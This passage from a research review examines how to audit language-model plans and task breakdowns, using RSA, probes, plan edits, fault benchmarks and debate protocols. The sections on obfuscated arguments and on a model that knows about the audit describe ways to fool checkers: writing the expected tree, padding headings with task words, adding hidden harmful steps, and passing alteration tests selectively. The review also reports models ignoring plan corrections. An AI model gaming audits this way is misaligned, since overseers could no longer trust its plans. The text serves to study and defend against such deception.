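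Wen and colleagues also faced a confound much like shared wording. The wrong pictures in each row included some from a task in the other room, so two steps could produce similar brain activity because their screens showed the same pictures. To account for this, they separated the recordings by which task had supplied the wrong pictures, which enlarged the matrix to 72 × 72, and added a term for visual overlap. Timing could also have made steps of the same task look similar, since scanner signals are slow and those steps follow one another closely. But the effect of task was no stronger for adjacent steps than for steps further apart. Differences in reaction time didn't explain the results either.

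The analysis focused on two brain networks. The multiple-demand network is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The default mode network often becomes less active during these tasks and seems to help when memory guides behavior. The table gives each effect size as Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its spread across people.

| Network | Item | Position | Task | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
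| Multiple-demand | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.04 | below 0.04 |
| Default mode | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.33 | below 0.04 |

Both networks distinguished items and positions, but only the default mode network distinguished tasks, and that effect was fairly small. Neither showed any sign of distinguishing rooms, even though participants had learned the tasks one room at a time. Wen and colleagues suggest that the networks might have distinguished rooms if the rooms had mattered for what participants had to do.

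For a written plan, the same regression could estimate the effects of a shared main heading, a shared subheading and position in the list. It needs the position term because position had the largest effect in the brain and correlates at 0.68 with the survey's tree. If a main heading has no detectable effect on the activations, it might be like the rooms, a correct label that the work doesn't require. Wen and colleagues also point out that each picture belonged to only one task, so they couldn't tell whether the brain represented the item alone or the item as part of its task. A test of plans could avoid this problem by including a step that occurs under two headings, such as checking a draft.

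Another brain-imaging experiment varied the structure of the task. Twenty people practised sorting stimuli that each combined two visual features with a sound. In the flat task, the correct category depended on all three features together, while in the hierarchical task, the sound determined which visual feature counted. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the sound feature from activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling behavior. The classifier was right 61.5% of the time in the hierarchical task and 53.1% in the flat one, where guessing would give 50%. In the hierarchical task, it also identified the sound in combinations of features that it hadn't seen in training (60.3%), but it couldn't do this reliably in the flat task.

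The feature's role in the task therefore seems to have affected how this region represented it. Attention may explain part of the difference, since the auditory cortex also encoded the sound more strongly in the hierarchical task. A researcher could apply this design to a model by having it carry out similar steps under a flat plan and a nested one. If the activations have the same geometry under both, the model probably doesn't use the nesting to carry out the steps.

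### Maps and plans inside language models

Researchers have found plan-like information in a language model's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, walk through mazes one move at a time. The prompt contained the whole maze as text, with one token per square. The researchers recorded activations in layers 7, 15 and 23 at three tokens just before the model began to reason and three just after it finished. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from these activations whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

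A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of the squares, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry, but the most likely positions they showed for the agent and the goal were usually within two squares of the true ones. The gap between the probes matters for RSA because information that only a nonlinear probe can read may have little effect on the distances between activations. A low correlation with the written plan therefore doesn't prove that the plan is absent from the activations.

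The results also depended on which token's activations were recorded. The decoded map was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves at once. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got the first move right 40% of the time and the first four all right 13% of the time. From activations recorded afterwards, the figures were 54% and 9%. Guessing would give 25% and 0.4%. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and later moves harder, so someone who recorded only the final token before an action might wrongly conclude that the model had no plan beyond the next move.

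Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's actions with the decoded maps. Depending on the size of the maze, 42% to 74% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often made mistakes because it represented the maze incorrectly. However, some wrong moves will look right on a blurry map by chance, and at every maze size the model's moves fitted the real maze at least as well as the decoded map. The researchers leave the question of whether the map causes the moves to future work.

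Usama and Chang tested that kind of causal link directly, but for a different kind of information. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether the model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The activations apparently contained information about correctness that had little effect on the models' answers. But the 1.5% comes from just five problems, the only ones that all 14 of the smaller models solved. The probe also barely beat guessing, so it may have missed the directions that do affect the answers.

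Their results on depth are clearer. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict correctness better than chance. The average CKA between different models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A match in the early layers may therefore reflect how models read a problem more than how they solve it. The models also resembled one another more on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), although the opposite was true in mathematics. If several models organise the steps of a project similarly internally, that isn't evidence that they have understood the project.

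Measuring which parts of the network each task depends on is one way to bring causation into the distance matrix itself. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* for a small network that lists the properties of 350 animals. Its 36 tasks correspond to kinds of property, such as behavior or size, and 24 units represent the task. The researchers worked out which combinations of units they could switch off without harming each task, and found that many units were highly active during tasks that barely needed them.

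Nam and colleagues then used RSA to compare two sets of distances between tasks, one based on which units each task depended on and the other on activations. The correlation was 0.89, so activations were a good guide to dependence in this network. It is unknown whether this holds for large models. Switching off every combination of units would be impractical in them, since 24 units already have about 17 million combinations and GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers per token in each layer.

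Zeng and Wang had models learn by trial and error whether each of four nonsense words called for "left" or "right". Occasionally, all four answers reversed without warning. A model that has learned this rule can correct all four answers after a single mistake. Open models did this in 16.2% of sessions without being trained for the task. In those sessions, the higher layers' encoding of which set of answers was in force carried over more reliably from one word to another. The researchers then trained the models to make the geometry of this encoding more regular, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions in which the models corrected all four answers after a single mistake rose to 43.2%.

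Applying the training only to the lower layers raised accuracy just after a reversal by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Applying it to the higher layers raised accuracy by 21 points. This is good evidence that the geometry can help a model reason, but weaker evidence that an unmodified model relies on it, because the training may have changed other things.

### Editing the written structure

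Text is easier to edit than activations, and anyone who can set a model's input can edit it. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into an answer. In one, the model graded a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric with set points for each item, then giving the resulting mark. In the others, it checked claims through yes-or-no questions, queried a table and traced a short program. The researchers changed part of the structure, returned it to the model with the original input and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited version.

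The tests covered twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. One score is the share of cases in which the model's answer fits the breakdown it wrote. A stricter score counts only cases in which the answer fits both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the stricter score averaged about 20 percentage points lower.

The drop was small where the model needed the structure. In grading, Llama-3.1 70B fell from 0.70 to 0.64. In program tracing, Qwen3-235B, the largest model, fell from 0.74 to 0.16, probably because it could work out the result from the program without the trace. An auditor who saw only that Qwen3-235B's answers usually agreed with its traces would have badly overestimated how much the model relied on them.

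Somov and colleagues also tried to make models follow the structure. Telling them that the structure took priority had inconsistent effects. Training them to prefer answers that followed the edits raised Qwen-3 8B's stricter score from 0.52 to 0.73 in grading, but left it at about 0.3 in fact-checking. By far the most effective change was to have a separate tool apply the rule to whatever structure the model passed on, which cut the gap to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. The model then only has to copy the structure correctly. For oversight, this favors having software execute the plan over trusting the model to follow it.

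A model that ignores a false value inserted into a program trace will give the correct output, so ignoring an edit isn't always a fault. But an overseer who corrects a plan needs the correction to have an effect, and the models generally followed corrections less often than they followed newly introduced errors.

Deleting parts of the text can show which levels of a search tree matter. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves and replies each model had considered. They then tried to predict the chosen move from the tree. One formula worked back from the deepest positions, assuming each player would choose the best reply. A short-sighted formula judged only the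 position immediately after each candidate move.

The short-sighted formula predicted the moves better for every model the researchers could fit. On turns where only one of the two formulas was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Earlier research on the same game found the opposite pattern in human players.

To test causation, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had them choose again.

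| Text removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0–2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0–1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole chosen branch | 32–60% |
| The same, with the first level of the chosen branch restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with the deeper levels restored too | 2.1–3.7% |

The models needed the first level of the chosen branch, but the deeper levels made almost no difference. A restored paragraph may already have contained a verdict that the model reached through deeper analysis. That would explain the deletion results, but it would less easily explain the success of the short-sighted formula. Games also differ from task breakdowns because their branches are alternatives rather than parts of one job. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to test each level of an outline separately, since a model may follow the main headings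 and ignore the details beneath them.

### Altering one subtask and tracing the change

A correlation between a plan and a model's activations shows that the plan's structure is present in the model, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. A combined test would change one subtask in the written plan and measure the effect on both the activations and the actions.

In the survey, suppose step c reads "draw the sample from customers of the past year". The researcher makes two copies of the plan. In one, c says "past month", which is just as sensible and doesn't contradict anything else in the prompt. In the other, c has the same meaning as the original but different wording. The test then runs as follows:

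1. Let the model carry out each version of the plan 20 times.
2. Record the activations just before each step, along with what the model does and which earlier results it uses.
3. For each step, measure how far the activations move between the original and the altered plan. Subtract how far they move between the original and the reworded plan, which allows for the effect of reading different words.
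4. Compare the pattern of changes with the plan's dependency graph.

In that graph, steps d to h all depend on the sample, while a and b don't. So if the plan is faithful, steps c to h should change and a and b should not. Under random labels, the probability that all six affected steps change more than the other two is 1 in 28, or 0.036.

However, differences between runs may simply build up over time, and steps a and b come first in the list. The researcher should therefore also test the order c, a, b, which the dependencies allow. Steps a and b should still stay the same, even though they now follow the altered step. If the questions change, perhaps to include one about last month's purchases, the model is using a link that is missing from its plan.

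The activations and actions may not agree:

| Activations | Actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | The model uses the subtask |
| Change | Stay the same | The model registers the subtask but doesn't act on it |
| Stay the same | Change | The recordings missed the relevant token or layer |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The model ignores the subtask, or the alteration was too small |

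Even when both the activations and the actions change, the activations may not be causing the actions. To check, the researcher can copy the activations for step c from a run with the altered plan into a run with the original plan. If the model then invites only last month's customers, those activations carry the instruction.

This procedure tests only one subtask. Testing all eight would take 340 runs, with the 20 runs of the original plan reused in every comparison. Outside auditors may also lack access to the activations. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their 27 models from the analysis because the developers released only summaries of the reasoning. For such models, an auditor can still alter the plan and observe what the model does.

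## Detecting faulty and deceptive breakdowns

A model can follow its plan exactly and still fail because the plan is bad. An auditor can test the plan by comparing it with a reference, or by reading it and checking each link and answer. The comparison uses a distance matrix, which records only the position of each listed step, so it always misses some kinds of fault.

### What a distance matrix can show

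| Fault | Example in the survey | Effect on the tree correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the wrong group | Sending the invitations sits with the reporting (d and e swapped) | Falls from 1 to 0.19 |
| Missing step | No pilot | Falls to 0.81, or stays at 1 if we drop the step |
| Repeated step | Cleaning appears under both main headings | Depends on which copy we count |
| Extra step | The customer list goes to an outside firm | None |
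| Reversed dependency | Cleaning needs the result of the analysis | None |
| False answer | The report gives the wrong satisfaction rate | None |

The extra step is probably the most dangerous of these. A step that nobody expected has no row in the matrix, so a plan could include sending the customer list to an outside firm just before the invitations go out and still score 1. Whoever sorts the plan should write down every part that matches no row, and somebody should read those parts.

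### How often models make these faults

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn real tasks, such as financial analysis and database queries, into dependency graphs of 10 to 1,000 steps. AI judges reviewed a sample of 70 graphs, and at least one judge rejected 24 of them (34%). The judges made 82 complaints about these graphs. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages.

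| Complaint | Count | Could a matrix on a fixed list show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work, such as a second layer that checks nearly every step of the first | 23 | Rarely |
| Details that the task didn't call for | 16 | No |
| One job split into many near-identical ones | 15 | No |
| Branches that never reach the final answer | 12 | Yes, with path lengths |
| Unrelated branches that all wait for one step | 12 | Yes, with path lengths |
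| Steps too small to be useful | 4 | No |

Path lengths could reveal the two faults in how branches connect. A dead-end branch lies further from the final step than it should, and a shared bottleneck brings unrelated branches closer together. But the other 58 complaints are about repeated, invented or overly fine-grained steps. These faults mostly disappear when someone sorts the plan's steps under a fixed list, so RSA would have missed about 70% of the judges' complaints.

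Direct checks can find some faults that don't show up in a matrix. Ren and colleagues used several rules, one of which assigns each step to a stage based on its wording, from gathering information to delivering the result. It flags a link when a step depends on another that belongs more than one stage later. This would catch a survey plan with all its arrows reversed, even though the plan's path lengths are perfect. It would miss a reversal between neighbouring stages.

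Direct checks also give conflicting results. For graphs of about 20 steps, the AI judge Gemini gave the dependencies an average score of 96 out of 100, while the judge GLM gave them 73. An auditor who relied on Gemini alone would have thought the dependencies were nearly perfect.

Models seem to find it harder to identify the dependencies between steps than to separate the steps themselves. In *GRAPHEVAL*, Revalor, Quer and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions in a few steps and to state which earlier steps each one needed. A second model then split the steps into single facts and carried the dependencies over. Across the four models tried in this second role, 88% to 99% of the facts were properly separated and at least 95% contained nothing invented, but only 69% to 77% of the dependencies were valid. The model that separated facts best, Gemini 3 Flash, did worst on dependencies.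 These models were dividing up finished reasoning. Planning a new task is different and probably harder, so the figures are only a rough guide to the quality of plans.

A correct result doesn't prove that the breakdown behind it was sound. Revalor and colleagues also checked whether every premise was true, every later fact followed from the facts it cited, and the reasoning as a whole supported the answer. They applied this check to medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got right by majority vote over 20 attempts but wrong under their own method of choosing an attempt. For 60% of these questions, the reasoning behind the winning answer was mostly unsound, although checking only the answers would have passed them all. The sample is unfavourable because of how the questions were selected.

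Even a sound breakdown can fail if the agents don't pass on their results. In the main tests by Ren and colleagues, models received a finished dependency graph, divided its steps among several agents and stated which results each agent had to send to the others. On graphs of 100 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 0.07 hand-offs on average and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini left out 22.7. On graphs of 1,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 left out 872. Newer models may do better, but a matrix of groupings couldn't show the improvement, because a missing hand-off doesn't change which steps are grouped together. A program can find every missing hand-off by comparing the plan with the graph. When the researchers used a simulator to add at most one useful hand-off to each plan for 20 real tasks, the average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

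### Checking that the parts add up

None of these checks will reliably find a step that the plan's author and the list's author both forgot. To find one, the auditor has to ask whether the listed steps would together complete the task. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) builds this requirement into a method for judging whether an AI agent has succeeded. A language model splits the claim that the agent did its task into subclaims, which must each be necessary and together be sufficient. For a bug fix, the subclaims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the fix caused no new ones. The model then attaches evidence from the record of the agent's work to each subclaim, and marks whether the evidence supports the subclaim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. Finally, it estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and multiplies the estimates.

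An auditor can ask the same two questions about a plan for a survey. The first is whether the survey could fail even if every step went well, which can reveal a missing step. Without a pilot it could, because nobody has checked whether people understand the questions. The second is whether the survey would still succeed without a given step, which can reveal an extra one. It would still succeed without sending the customer list to an outside firm, so that step needs an explanation. The auditor can answer both questions without a reference tree.

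On three sets of agent tasks, King and colleagues' method estimated the probability of success more accurately than asking a model directly. Their best version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. When they removed parts of the method, they found that the gains came from scoring the subclaims and combining the scores, not from building the graph alone. We may learn little from a breakdown's structure about whether the work succeeded until somebody has judged the pieces.

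### Obfuscated arguments

All of these faults could be accidents. A deceptive breakdown is designed to get a wrong or harmful result past a checker. The best-studied kind is the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

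In each round of this strategy, the debater asserts a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say and be strong enough to support the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false assumptions that make the answer easy to defend. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

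The standard example uses prime numbers, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that 5,989 is prime, when it is 53 × 113. A number of this size that isn't prime must have a prime factor below 78, so the AI splits the numbers up to 80 into eight intervals (1 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on) and makes a separate claim for each that it contains no prime factor of 5,989. Only the claim about 51 to 60 is false.

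Anyone can find this error with a few divisions. The quick test still works for a number with several hundred digits, but no fast way to find the factors is publicly known. Both AIs then know that the argument contains a false claim, but neither can say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this version with many intervals, where the dishonest AI splits the challenged interval again in every round. The original version by Barnes and Christiano has only two claims. They doubt that it would cause real trouble, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so a failure to find the error means little. They found nothing comparable that would discredit the physics arguments.

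RSA can't detect the false claim. If we label the intervals a to h and pair the neighbours, the breakdown has the same tree as the survey. If the reference comes from an honest mathematician who divides the search for factors in the same way, the correlation is 1 and p is 0.003. Changing the answer for interval f from "no factor" to "one factor" reverses the conclusion about 5,989, but all 28 distances stay the same, and so does the score.

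RSA might still help if obfuscated arguments had unusual structures, but Barnes and Christiano found this kind of clue unreliable. The structures do sometimes differ. A mathematician who wanted to show that 5,989 isn't prime would run the quick test and prove that the test is reliable, which looks nothing like a list of intervals. But experts often reach an answer through intuitions that a lay judge has no reason to trust, so even an honest expert may have to argue by a different route. Length is also an unreliable clue. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and a single error could have undermined it.

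Random checks don't help much either. If one claim in 1,000 is false, 100 random checks will find it 10% of the time. Scoring each claim separately and multiplying the scores, as King and colleagues do, can also fail because it treats the claims as independent. An evaluator who knows that one of the eight intervals contains a factor, but not which, should give each claim a 7/8 chance of being true. Multiplying these estimates gives a 34% chance that 5,989 is prime, but the correct chance is zero because one of the claims must be false.

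### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the false claim. One AI, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, estimates the probability of each subclaim and of every combination of them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question, which the prover splits in turn. In the last round, a human judges one small claim directly.

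The prover earns points by exposing errors in the estimates. Apart from a weight that makes later rounds count for more, the reward in each round is

reward = s × (result − earlier estimate).

Here s is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low and −1 if the prover said it was too high. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from the estimator's probabilities, and the result is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the draw.

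In the example, the estimator says that exactly one of the eight claims is false and that each has a 7/8 chance of being true. This agrees with its earlier estimate that 5,989 has no chance of being prime, so the prover gains nothing in the first round. Suppose the prover then picks an interval at random and says that the estimate of 7/8 is too low. Seven times out of eight, the interval contains no factor and the prover gains 1/8. One time in eight, it does contain one and the prover loses 7/8. The average gain is

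7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

The estimator has neutralised the argument without knowing where the factor is.

An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires a stability condition. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the overall answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If the estimator rates a true claim as false, its estimates can be consistent only if it is wrong by at least 1/ρ about some subclaim, and the prover can point to that subclaim.

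For a claim that a drug works because two thirds of the studies found that it does, ρ is 4, so some estimate must be off by at least a quarter, an error that is easy to expose. If a claim is true only when all eight of its subclaims are, ρ is 8, and the estimator can spread its error so that no estimate is off by more than an eighth. With 1,000 subclaims, every estimate could be within a thousandth of the truth while the overall answer was completely wrong, and the prover would get almost no reward for pointing out the errors.

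Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results, which they corrected in July 2026 after finding a mistake in their earlier definition of stability. A prover with a stable breakdown who can answer every subclaim in it comes out ahead against any estimator. For every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the breakdown is unstable. This estimator may require a lot of computation, because the amount includes a factor of 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 17 million for eight. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good one exists but not that training would find it.

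The protocol also rejects true claims when the prover can't find a stable breakdown, because it can't distinguish fragile honest arguments from fragile dishonest ones. Distinguishing them was the problem Barnes and Christiano started with. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then lose honest arguments that depend on every step. The protocol therefore doesn't resolve the original examples, unless the honest physics debaters could have built sturdier cases from independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep this kind of debate for fuzzier ones.

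RSA can't test for stability, because stability depends on the rule for combining the answers. A claim with eight subclaims has the same tree whether all of them have to be true or only most of them.

### A model that knows about the audit

A model that knows how the audit works can write its breakdown to get a high score. Manipulating a CKA score requires access to a network's activations, but any competent planner can write the tree that an expert would draw. For the survey, it only has to split the list in half. The model can then cause harm by adding a step, giving a false answer, or ignoring the plan. If developers reward a model for high scores during training, it may learn to do this even if nobody intends it to.

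Simple direct checks can be fooled by the same trick. Part of the coverage rule in the study by Ren and colleagues requires the graph to contain at least 35% of the 40 most frequent words in the original task. A model could satisfy that part by copying the task description into its headings.

Keeping the reference tree secret helps a little, because the model can't copy its quirks. If the list of steps is also secret, the model has no information about which steps the auditor is checking. But if an honest model can match the reference by understanding the task, a dishonest one can too. Drawing the reference at random from several very different ones would make it harder to guess, but honest models would fail as often as dishonest ones.

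Asking a model for its plan many times doesn't expose the deception if it gives the same false plan each time. Revalor and colleagues score how well 20 of a model's chains of reasoning agree with one another. To test the score, they replaced more and more of the chains with near-copies of a single one. By the end, the score had risen to about 0.9 on every set of questions. They acknowledge that the score can't distinguish real agreement from repetition of the same error.

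Altering a plan to test whether the model uses it is a better defence against a decoy plan, since a model that ignores its plan will usually ignore the alteration too. A model that recognises the test could follow the altered plan just to pass, so the altered plans have to look like ordinary work. Having software carry out the plan is a stronger defence. Neither defence stops a model that writes a harmful plan and follows it, so somebody also has to read the steps and ask what each one is for.

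### How many alarms would be real

Deceptive breakdowns may be rare, and when a fault is rare, most of an audit's flags can be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of breakdowns are bad, and that an audit flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Only about 14% of the flagged breakdowns would then be bad.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
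| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are real. For half of them to be real, the audit could flag no more than about 0.8% of the good breakdowns. That would be hard to achieve with a single reference, because sensible people group the same work differently. (The 5% in this example has nothing to do with the 5% level of a permutation test. That test limits how often an unrelated outline passes, and here we are counting good outlines that fail.)

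A second check on the flagged breakdowns would reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 64 bad breakdowns and about 25 good ones stay flagged, so 72% of those still flagged are bad. However, 36 bad breakdowns now go undetected instead of 20. Two checks that use the same reference won't make independent mistakes, so the second should be of a different kind.

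Alarms are much more reliable for ordinary faults, which are more common. If a third of breakdowns are faulty, roughly the share that the judges in *OrchBench* rejected, the same error rates would make 89% of the alarms real. For deception, the 80% detection rate is also too optimistic, because the model can write the expected tree. The audit then flags bad breakdowns no more often than good ones, so it catches 5 of the 100 bad breakdowns and raises 500 alarms in total. One alarm in a hundred is real, the same rate as picking breakdowns at random.

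### A validation study

To find the real error rates, researchers could plant faults on purpose and see which methods catch them:

1. Collect 100 tasks of about forty steps. For each one, get reference trees from several experts and a breakdown that all of them accept.
2. Make faulty copies of each breakdown with one planted fault apiece, covering every kind of fault in the first table above as well as obfuscated arguments.
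3. For every faulty copy, make an honest control that changes the outline by about as much but does no harm.
4. Give a model a harmful side goal, explain how the audit works and ask it to write plans that pass. As controls, have the same model write plans with the same explanation but no side goal.
5. Run RSA and the direct checks on everything, without telling the people or models involved which plans are faulty.
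6. Use separate pilot tasks to set each method's threshold so that it flags 5% of the honest controls. Then compare how many faulty plans each method catches.

The controls in the third step largely determine whether the study is fair. In the survey, the d–e swap is a fault and the plan for a writer and a statistician isn't, though both have a correlation of 0.19 with the reference tree. RSA would separate good breakdowns from bad ones perfectly if the controls were untouched copies of the accepted breakdown, but not at all if the control were the plan for a writer and a statistician.

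The direct checks are the baseline because they take little effort and can find faults that RSA can't. They should include rules for the links, the two questions about whether the parts add up, and a person who simply reads the outline, with as much time as RSA's references and sorting take. The AI judges should come from at least two developers, given how far apart Gemini and GLM were, and none of them should have written the plans. RSA is worth adding only if it catches faults that the direct checks miss, without raising the share of false alarms. For the plans in the fourth step, the researchers should also let the model do the work and run tests of use, since some of those plans will be decoys.

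The copies with false answers or reversed links provide a check on the study itself, because RSA with tree distances should flag about 5% of them, the same share as for the controls. If it flags many more, these copies must differ from the controls in some other way, and the researchers should find out how before trusting the other results.

With 100 faulty copies of one kind and a detection rate of 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which is good enough for a first study. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger sample. Even if a method flags none of 300 honest controls, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 1%. Small differences in this rate matter because, in the example where 1% of breakdowns are bad, cutting it from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to 45%.

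The researchers should report the results for each kind of fault separately, because an overall detection rate would depend mostly on how many misplaced steps they planted.
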